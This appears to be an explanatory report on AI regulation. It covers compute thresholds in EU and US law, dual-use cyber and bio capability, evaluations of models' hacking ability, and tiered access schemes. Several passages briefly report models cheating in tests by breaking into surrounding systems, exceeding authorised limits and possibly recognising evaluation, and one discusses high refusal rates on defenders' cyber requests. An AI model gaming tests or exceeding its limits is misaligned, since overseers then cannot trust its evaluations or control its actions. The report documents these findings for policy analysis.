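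| **EU AI Act: modified models** | One third of the original model's training compute | None | The modifying company takes on a provider's duties | Same guidelines |
| **US Executive Order 14110** | $10^{26}$ FLOP, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The Commerce Department could replace both figures | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| **California SB 1047** | $10^{26}$ FLOP | Compute cost above $100 million | Safety duties | Vetoed September 2024 |
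| **California SB 53** | $10^{26}$ FLOP, including later fine-tuning | Heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Duties to publish information and report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| **New York RAISE Act, as amended** | $10^{26}$ FLOP | Annual revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Duties to publish information and report incidents | Takes effect January 2027 |

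New York's legislature first chose a spending test of $100 million in compute costs across all of a developer's frontier models. Amendments later replaced it with a revenue test like California's. Illinois lawmakers have also considered a frontier AI bill, SB 315, and members of Congress have considered another, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

The draft guidelines set the lowest EU threshold at $10^{22}$ FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and a training run of that size costs about $14,000. The Commission raised the threshold to $10^{23}$ after concluding that the models it had found below that level came from universities and non-profits doing research, which it did not think the Act should cover.

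### What follows from crossing a line

Under none of these laws does crossing the line amount to a finding that a model is dangerous. In the United States, the developer has to publish or report certain things. In the EU, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Models with such capabilities count as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe what happens next:

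1. The developer estimates the total compute before the main training run. If the estimate exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, so the notice may arrive before training begins.
2. It can argue in the notice that the model will not be among the most advanced, using benchmark results or forecasts from smaller models. The developer has to supply the evidence. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risks that they address.
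3. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, they end. If the facts later change substantially, the developer must notify again.

The argument should get easier to win over time, because the standard of "the most advanced models" rises while the Act's threshold stays at $10^{25}$ FLOP until the Commission changes it. Belfield puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A developer that used that much compute today would exceed the threshold, but it could reasonably argue that its model was well behind the most advanced ones, which now take far more.

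In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expects the compute threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because the Act's other definitions are vague and a regulator with limited staff needs a definite way to decide which models to examine.

### What goes into the count

The Commission's general rule is that a developer counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the main training run, post-training, and the generation of synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100.

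Developers don't have to count compute used for safety tests or for experiments that improved the model only by teaching the researchers something. They can also leave out compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because that data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. This exception is practical, but it seems to let a developer lower its count by publishing its synthetic data.

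The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. A developer that used $1.04 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP could therefore report $8 \times 10^{24}$ in good faith and stay outside the systemic-risk rules.

### Five hard cases

A training run estimated at $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP is over the EU threshold even if the estimate is 30% too high, so the developer has to notify the Commission. The run is less than a fifth of the American threshold, so neither California's law nor New York's applies to it, whatever the developer's revenue.

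**The same model, modified by another company with $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP more.** The EU's one-third rule sets the limit at

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1.8 \times 10^{25} = 6 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The company has exceeded this threshold, so it becomes the provider of the modified model. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission and assess the risks. Its technical documentation only needs to cover the changes. If the original developer had done the same work, the Commission would have treated the result as a later stage of the same model. The combined total of $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations is still well below California's threshold.

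Developers often keep the original training compute secret. A company that cannot find out or estimate it has to use a different limit, one third of $10^{25}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. A modification using $5 \times 10^{24}$ would therefore make a company a provider only if it did not know the original figure.

The rule can also leave nobody responsible for a model above the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a company adds $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to another developer's model of $9 \times 10^{24}$. The total is $1.1 \times 10^{25}$, which is over the threshold. The original developer's model was below it, and the second company is probably not a provider because it added less than a third of the original compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the one-third limit as deliberately high, so that most companies can fine-tune models without taking on a provider's duties.

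Suppose a model has 150 billion active weights and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, using $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. It needs about $3 \times 10^{11}$ operations to produce a token. For a hard problem, its owner could have it make 100 attempts, each with 100,000 tokens of reasoning, and keep the best answer. That takes $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations, 10,000 times as many as a 1,000-token reply, and it may solve problems that the short reply would get wrong. None of this computation counts towards the threshold unless the developer uses the output for training.

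Adding inference compute to the total would not solve the problem, because total inference mostly measures how popular a model is. With 100 million short replies a day, the same model would use another $10^{24}$ operations in about a month and cross the threshold without becoming any more capable. A limit on compute per answer would be closer to what regulators care about, but it would need its own threshold, since even the heavy answer takes only about a three-millionth of the training compute.

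**A small model distilled from a large one.** Distillation means training a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Suppose a student with 10 billion weights trains on 2 trillion tokens written by the $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ model:

| | FLOP | Does it count towards the EU's $10^{25}$ line? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ | Yes |
| Having the teacher write the text | $8 \times 10^{23}$ | Yes, if the text stays private |
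| Training the teacher | $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ | No |

The student is probably a general-purpose model, since its own training compute exceeds $10^{23}$. But its counted compute totals $9.2 \times 10^{23}$, less than a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold. If the teacher's training also counted, the student would be far over the threshold. The Commission may have good reason to exclude the teacher's training, since many small models learn partly from larger ones and remain much weaker. However, a student that is weak at most things could still pick up one dangerous skill.

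The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. At the prices assumed here, the student model would cost about $1.3 million, so it would have fallen below that threshold too.

A model that only processes protein or DNA sequences is not a general-purpose model under the Commission's guidelines, because it generates no language, images or video and handles a narrow range of tasks. The systemic-risk rules therefore cannot apply to it, however much compute its training used. The Commission gives the similar example of a weather model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP.

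Executive Order 14110 would have treated such a model differently, because its threshold for models trained on biological data was a thousand times lower than its general one. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took just over $10^{24}$ FLOP to train by the company's account, about ten times the biological threshold. Since the order was revoked, none of the laws in the table covers a model like this. Anderljung and colleagues would leave narrow models to existing law, on the grounds that whoever builds a dangerous one has shown their intent. That reasoning doesn't apply well to a protein model that its developer built to design medicines and someone else uses to design a toxin.

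### How well compute tracks risk

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Sara Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Better data, post-training and inference methods allow small models to outperform larger ones. If so, a threshold may cover a mediocre large model but not a better small one.

DeepSeek's V3 is evidence for her view. By the usual formula, its main training run took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. This is a third of the EU threshold and about a sixth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, yet DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of leading closed models in late 2024. A threshold based on GPT-4 would not have covered a model that came out less than two years later and was probably better.

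Bommasani and colleagues add that training compute does not measure how a developer distributes a model or how people use it. A model that never leaves a laboratory can have used as much compute as one that millions of people rely on. Models for text, images and video also use very different amounts of compute, so a single threshold will not mean the same thing for all of them.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure. They think regulators should use it as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer attention, but should not rely on it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. Bommasani and colleagues largely agree and recommend that lawmakers who use compute at all use it as a low-effort initial screen.

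Treating a compute threshold as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. The developer of a harmless model has to do some tests and paperwork, which cost little compared with a large training run, and then the matter can end. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because a first filter works only if it catches most of them, and developers of models below the line have no duty to look for the danger.

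*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, 2025) identifies four ways a developer can get a more capable model without crossing a training-compute threshold. The developer can fine-tune an existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a small trained model into a larger one, or use more compute at inference. A developer might do any of these just to save money, so a model can stay below the threshold even if no one intends to evade the law.

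The Commission's later guidelines close some of these gaps. A developer that starts from existing weights generally has to count the compute that produced them, so it can no longer leave out the earlier training by expanding a small model. Fine-tuning by the original developer also counts. The main remaining gaps are inference, distillation, and modifications by other companies that use less than one third of the original model's training compute.

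Of these, inference has attracted the most attention. In January 2025, several developers were reportedly disappointed with their largest training runs and were turning to models that reason at length before answering. Caputo warned that month that laws built around large training runs would no longer capture the source of new capabilities, and that more companies would be able to compete near the frontier. Part of his concern has since become less pressing, because developers use further training to teach models to reason, and the Commission counts compute that updates the weights. It still does not count the extra compute that a user or deployer uses on each problem.

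Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability needing $10^{26}$ FLOP of training might need only $10^{24}$ if the model uses enough compute at inference. He presents this as a possibility, not a measurement, and the actual reduction must vary a great deal between tasks. Repeated attempts help most when correct answers are easy to recognise, as they are for many programming problems.

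Ansari still thinks training thresholds are useful as a first screen, but he wants further rules on inference, enforced largely through the companies that host models. He examines 20 possible mechanisms and finds that 15 are already supported by some commercial technology. None would be adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself. Hosting companies would also have to monitor individual requests, which intrudes on users' privacy much more than counting chips in a training run does. People who run open weights on their own machines would largely escape such rules.

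### Whether to raise the line or lower it

Almost everyone agrees that thresholds need regular updating, but they disagree about the direction. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year, the slowest of the estimates Barnett cites, then a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today will take $10^{25}$ in about two years, and lawmakers would have to lower the threshold to keep covering it. But the compute used in frontier training runs has been doubling about every six months, according to Ansari's earlier paper, so a threshold meant to cover only the frontier would have to rise.

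Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what the law is for. If lawmakers worry about unfamiliar risks from models more capable than any before, they should raise the threshold as the frontier advances. Belfield describes the threshold as a figure meant to rise so that it affects only a few systems, and Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to $10^{26}$. But if lawmakers worry about a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, that ability does not become safer because better models exist. A rising threshold would exempt models that have it while they were becoming cheaper to train.

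*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts how the coverage of California's SB 1047 changed within a few months. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2024. As training became more efficient, this test would have brought in models trained with less compute. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the test with a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million. Because computing gets cheaper, a training run of a given size could later have fallen below that threshold. At the trend of 38% a year that Cottier and colleagues use, a $140 million run would cost about $100 million a year later.

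Some governments can also change a threshold more easily than others. The European Commission can amend the Act's figure itself. California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions each year, but the legislature has to adopt them. A US federal agency would usually need several months to several years to change a regulation. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so an agency would be safer with explicit permission from Congress.

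*Legal Considerations* warns that an agency explicitly allowed to update a compute figure might still not be allowed to replace compute with another measure. The supercomputer controls had this kind of problem when the government's measure of speed became obsolete, and for several years they were ineffective at best. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that lawmakers provide a way to change the measure as well as the number.

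### Testing for capability, money or users instead

A test based on capability would cover small but capable models that a compute threshold misses, and it would exempt large models that are harmless. Its main drawback is that a developer cannot apply it with any confidence before training, so duties about the training run itself, such as protecting the weights from theft, would begin too late.

Capability is also much harder to measure than compute. Suppose a law covered every model with a 50% time horizon above 50 hours. On METR's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt at 11.3 hours if its cheating attempts counted as failures, and covered at 71 hours if they were discarded. A 30% error in estimating training compute would be small next to that more than sixfold difference. A company with billions of dollars at stake would contest how the cheating attempts were scored. Capability tests seem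 better suited to deciding what a developer must do once the law covers it, when testers can use several measures and explain their judgement.

A spending test excludes small developers more directly than a compute test does. But companies pay different prices for the same chips, and a company that owns its data centres has to put a price on its own use of them. SB 1047 dealt with this by using average market prices for cloud computing. Like a compute test, a spending test misses developers who train capable models efficiently enough to stay below the threshold.

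The $500 million revenue test indicates which companies can afford the heavier duties, but it is a poor guide to whose models are dangerous. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. If a company like that used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train a model, it would fall under California's basic rules but not the heavier ones.

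A law can also base its threshold on the number of users, as the EU does for online platforms with at least 45 million a month. This makes sense for harms that grow with use, such as widespread errors or bias. It works badly for rare, severe misuse, which may take only one person. The developer of an open-weights model also may not know how many users the model has.

The AI Act comes closest to combining these tests. Training compute creates the presumption, but the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold after considering its benchmark results, size and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Designation could cover a distilled student model or one that uses a lot of compute at inference, provided that somebody notices it. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to such models, but their developers do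 not have to, because the duty to notify currently depends entirely on training compute.

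## Dual-use capability in a single model

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for the harm people could do with a model. The capabilities behind the worst of that harm are often useful ones. A capability is dual-use if it serves both legitimate and seriously harmful ends. The definition specifies serious harm because nearly every tool can hurt someone. Finding flaws in software is a clear example, since it is a necessary step both for a company repairing a flaw and for a criminal using one to break in.

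### From capability to harm

People who call a model dangerous may be talking about what it can do, what it tends to do, the help it gives someone, or the harm they expect from it. Evidence about one of these can be weak evidence about the others.

A capability is something a model can do with suitable instructions, tools and computing power. A tendency is how often the model does something when nobody has asked for it. Anderljung and colleagues, for example, distinguish a future model's ability to deceive its users from its propensity to do so. Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other means that person has:

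$$U = P(\text{success with the model}) - P(\text{success without it})$$

A very capable model may give a particular person no uplift. A professional hacker may succeed without it, and a beginner may be unable to follow its advice.

Expected harm also depends on how many people try, how much damage each success does and how well defenders respond. Suppose a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, an uplift of two percentage points. If 1,000 people try, about 30 succeed instead of 10. If the model also leads another 1,000 people to try, about 60 succeed. Saying that the model tripled each person's chance is uninformative without the starting point, because a rise from one in a million to three in a million is also a tripling.

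Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a world that already has search engines, textbooks, hacking tools and other models. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of success with the internet alone, 6% with an existing open-weights model, and 7% with a new model. The new model's uplift is five percentage points over the internet alone, but releasing it adds only one point to what the novice could already achieve with the existing model.

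The right comparison depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to release one model can reasonably cite the one point it adds. But if every developer does this, ten releases could add ten points even though none looks important on its own. Lawmakers writing rules for all frontier models should compare them with a world that has none. Restricting one model prevents very little while an equally useful one is free to download, which is a reason not to restrict it.

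### Why developers can't just remove the harmful skill

A model's hacking ability can come from its general skill with software, so a developer can't simply leave it out like a separate feature. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the cybersecurity strength of Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company announced in April 2026, as a direct result of its general ability to understand and modify complex software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on any security tasks, and that the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously.

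Developers can also deliberately improve a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model, specifically for security research. It solved 48.5% of the tasks in a test of exploiting known flaws, compared with 32.1% for the previous cyber model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. A developer can skip this extra training, but a good programming model will still be fairly good at finding flaws. Dangerous biological knowledge may be easier to separate from useful skills, because a model can write good code without knowing the details of particular pathogens.

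A model often can't tell who is asking for help or why. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this problem for phishing emails, and it also arises in security work. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask a model to find the flaws in a hospital's software is an attacker. A developer that refuses all of them turns away 999 defenders for every attacker it stops.

Developers have mostly chosen to refuse dual-use cyber requests. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across frontier models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its safeguards may also interrupt tasks unrelated to security, especially ones that an agent works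 on for a long time. Interrupted tasks stop if they came through the API.

### Simulated attacks on a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 the model became the first to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

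A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. In OpenAI's own runs, GPT-5.5 completed it twice and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol completed it 7 times.

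With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds in 3 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The rise from 3 to 6 could therefore be partly luck, although the result on the second simulation also suggests an improvement. The conditions also favoured the attacker. AISI told the model to attack and gave it a starting position inside the network. Nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has gained access to them, but said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

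The test may have understated the model's ability, because AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens and performance was still improving at the cap. AISI's collection of shorter tasks is too easy. Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time, under a much lower token cap, so they can no longer be used to measure how much better the next model is.

The simulation compared models with each other, not people with and without a model, so it measured capability rather than uplift. But when a model can carry out a whole attack by itself, the two are nearly the same for a beginner, because someone who had almost no chance alone would gain roughly the model's success rate if he could get it to cooperate. The user's lack of skill then no longer offers much protection, so safeguards matter more for an agent than for a chatbot that gives advice.

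### OpenAI's "Critical" level

Developers have written their own scales for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cybersecurity, "High" and "Critical". A model is Critical if it can do either of two things:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-secured critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
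- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-secured target when someone gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. In August, it said it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met that threshold.

Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the training data might have included the answers. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had Astra test a well-secured browser and operating system, and it found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. Because these were real products, the results are stronger evidence than those from a simulation with no defences,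 but they don't show how Astra would do against a security team watching a live network.

OpenAI set the threshold and judged its own model against it. The designation is more believable because it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but a warning that a model is extraordinarily good at hacking also advertises the model to security teams.

The same document shows why what a model can do and what it tends to do need to be measured separately. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated setting where they could cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. The result is encouraging, though Astra may have recognised that it was being tested. International Business Times reports that GPT-6 Cyber went beyond its authorised limits in 0.07% of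 graded runs without its usual safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

In cyber tests, a model can act on its own. Making a pathogen requires a person to work with cells and equipment, and a model that answers virology questions well may not help much in the lab. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

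Researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked through five laboratory tasks that together resemble the production of a virus, using a harmless one. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to choose their own materials from a long inventory. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety filters were off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

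The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four people in the model group managed it (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). In terms of the formula, the measured uplift was

$$U = 5.2\% - 6.6\% = -1.4\ \text{percentage points}$$

With so few successes, the true difference between the groups could plausibly lie anywhere from about nine percentage points below zero to six above. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to succeed. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it doesn't show that the models were useless.

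The smaller results suggest that the models helped a little. 68.8% of the model group succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

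The effect seems to have been weak partly for practical reasons. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices could not spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a laboratory technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. During the trial, people with access to models came to see them as less useful, while people without access came to see them as more useful.

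The trial supports only limited conclusions about current frontier models. It tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. Its participants were novices, so it provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. In other ways, the work was easier than a real attacker's, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to combine the tasks into one project.

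Anthropic has assessed later models and the help they could give more capable people. Its CB-1 threshold covers significant help to people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage. Anthropic has had extra safeguards against help with known weapons since May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would provide such help. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which reports on the models' tests and risks, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached CB-2. The judgement about well-resourced attackers is compatible with the trial, since a well-funded team can use advice that a novice could not. But it is a company's judgement about its own product, and nobody appears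 to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

### Access by tier

Since the text of a request doesn't reveal who sent it, developers have begun to check the sender. They offer the public a version that refuses advanced cyber requests and give fuller access to people they have vetted.

| Route | Who can use it | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| **Public models** | Anyone | Ordinary secure programming, but little advanced security work |
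| **Project Glasswing (Anthropic)** | About 200 organisations that Anthropic selected | Claude Mythos Preview, for finding and fixing flaws |
| **Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic)** | Security professionals who apply and qualify | Three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models, with fewer blocks |
| **Daybreak Blue (OpenAI)** | Approved defenders | General models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work |
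| **Daybreak Red (OpenAI)** | Approved customers who do authorised security testing | Models trained specifically for cybersecurity |

Glasswing began in April 2026 with partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and up to $100 million in credits to pay for their use of the model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* advises most defenders to start with Blue in the company's scheme. According to Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's verification programme, Anthropic unblocks high-risk work with a clear defensive purpose for verified users, but still blocks activities such as writing ransomware.

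A large part of the case for tiers is that they can give defenders a capability first, with time to repair flaws before attackers have the means to find them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other developers would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that a developer who hosts a model can also monitor its use, slow it down or cut off a customer, but loses all these options over any copy whose weights it publishes.

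Some defenders in Anthropic's pilot reported using this access to find at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). One analyst at the contractor Booz Allen reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that the company says used to take a larger team months. However, the participants counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been repaired.

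OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites better evidence that the findings are real. In a November report, two EU cybersecurity bodies described using several frontier models to review 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws the models found and confirmed 95% of them.

Finding flaws helps defenders only if they repair them. Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that automated searches for flaws could help defence more than attack, provided that defenders patch flaws faster than attackers exploit them. Anthropic now says that the slow part is checking, reporting and repairing what the models find. A head start of 6 to 12 months is much less useful to a hospital that takes two years to replace its software.

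### Who qualifies, and who decides

Anthropic chose Glasswing partners whose software many others depend on. For most of these partners, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to allocate limited access, but it leaves out small companies and volunteers, who often have the weakest defences. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Even at the low end of that estimate, 200 partners would be about one in a thousand of them.

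The Cyber Verification Program is meant to reach more of them. Under Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*, business customers on its API or Enterprise plan can apply for any level, while subscribers to several cheaper plans are eligible for one called Defense Access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes another route, in which approved companies build its restricted models into their own security products and services. This spreads the benefit to organisations that would never apply, but OpenAI then depends on its partners to know who their customers are.

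The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their objection is about marginal risk, which depends on how capable the open models are. If they are nearly as good, the restrictions do little to stop attackers and hinder defenders a lot, but if they are well behind, the restrictions deny attackers a real advantage. The gap closes with time, so a limit that makes sense when a model first appears may do more harm than good a year later, and developers should loosen it as open models catch up.

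Vetting users does not separate defence from attack either. In practice, the developer decides which attackers it is willing to serve. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* relays a June report in the Financial Times that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. Many people would consider that legitimate, but a government targeted by those operations would not.

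According to the same article, India's national cyber agency was a candidate for access in June and had only recently received it by November. The agency runs only small experiments because it doesn't want to send sensitive data about critical systems to a model on someone else's servers. A country in this position depends on a foreign company to grant access and to keep its data confidential.

Toh and Jain compare developers, regulators, and independent bodies as candidates for deciding who gets which level of access. Developers can decide quickly, but nobody checks their decisions. Regulators have more authority but are slow, and their thresholds are coarse. Toh and Jain prefer independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, which would publish criteria and certify each system's level against them. This would make the criteria more consistent, but someone would still have to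 judge individual applicants, and a safety institute may know less about a small security firm than the firm's existing suppliers do.

After the preview of Mythos, the US administration considered requiring developers to get its clearance before releasing certain frontier models, The National Law Review reported in May 2026. Meanwhile CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, was making voluntary agreements with developers to evaluate their models for national security risks.

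### Penetration-testing tools

Companies have long paid specialists to break into their systems and report how they did it, a practice called penetration testing. The tools for this work are also useful to criminals. Metasploit, first released in 2003, is a free collection of ready-made ways to exploit known flaws. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product, imitates an attacker who is already inside a network. Its maker screens buyers, but criminals have used pirated copies for years. In 2023, the company and Microsoft obtained a US court order to disrupt the servers running those copies.

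Tiered access therefore predates frontier models, and unauthorized users have gotten around it before. A hosted frontier model is easier to control than Cobalt Strike was, because the customer never receives a copy to pirate.

The models' capabilities are a larger departure from earlier software. Metasploit mostly packages exploits for known flaws, and users need to know a good deal about networks to get far with it. Mythos Preview and Astra can find new flaws and carry out many of the steps in an attack themselves. Updating software protects people against most of the exploits in Metasploit, but not against a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.

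The older tools were also separate products, so a company could refuse to sell someone Cobalt Strike without affecting that person's ability to write ordinary programs. But when a developer blocks security work in a general model, the model becomes worse at programming for everyone who hasn't passed the developer's checks.

Criminal law also relied on attack tools being separate from legitimate software. In 2007, Germany made it a crime to produce or supply programs whose purpose is to commit certain computer offences. Security professionals feared that this would outlaw their work, but in 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the law covers only programs whose makers intended them for such offences, not every program that could be used to commit them. Under such a test, a frontier model would be lawful almost regardless of how well it can attack a network, since its developer built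 it for many other purposes. The developer's own rules would then be the main limit on who can use that ability.

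## Export law applied to code and to models

US export law depends more on what a product can do, where it is going and who will use it than on what its maker intended. The law can therefore restrict a product that has many innocent uses. In June 2026 the US government used it to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. The government had earlier tried to control ordinary software in the same way, but had mostly backed down.

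### Encryption on the Munitions List

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Armies and spies were long its main users, and the United States listed encryption software alongside weapons on its Munitions List. Sending it abroad required a licence from the State Department. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread to other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which people could legally send abroad and scan back into a computer.

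Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised, including its source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. He argued that source code is speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, and that requiring permission to publish it was therefore a prior restraint. This is a restriction on speech before it happens, which US courts rarely allow. The trial judge agreed with him, and in May 1999 so did a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court, by two votes to one. The majority objected particularly to officials' discretion to refuse a licence on broad national security grounds, with no firm deadline and no review by a court.

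The Ninth Circuit's 1999 ruling in *Bernstein*, often cited for the principle that code is speech, never became binding precedent. The court withdrew it that autumn to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the suit ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the question. The panel had also limited its decision to source code and left open whether compiled programs, which people can't easily read, deserve the same protection. The Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

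Commercial pressure probably did as much as the courts to end the controls. In the mid-1990s, US companies could generally export mass-market software only with encryption keys of up to 40 bits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. There are 65,536 ($2^{16}$) times fewer 40-bit keys, so a comparable search would have taken about three seconds. Foreign companies could sell the stronger products that online shops needed.

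The government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. In November 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's more lenient controls. For two years, companies could export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. From January 2000, they could sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a single technical review. Anyone could also post freely available source code online after notifying the government.

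The controls did lasting damage to security. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the old export-grade encryption and that attackers could trick some browsers into using it.

### Controls on hacking tools

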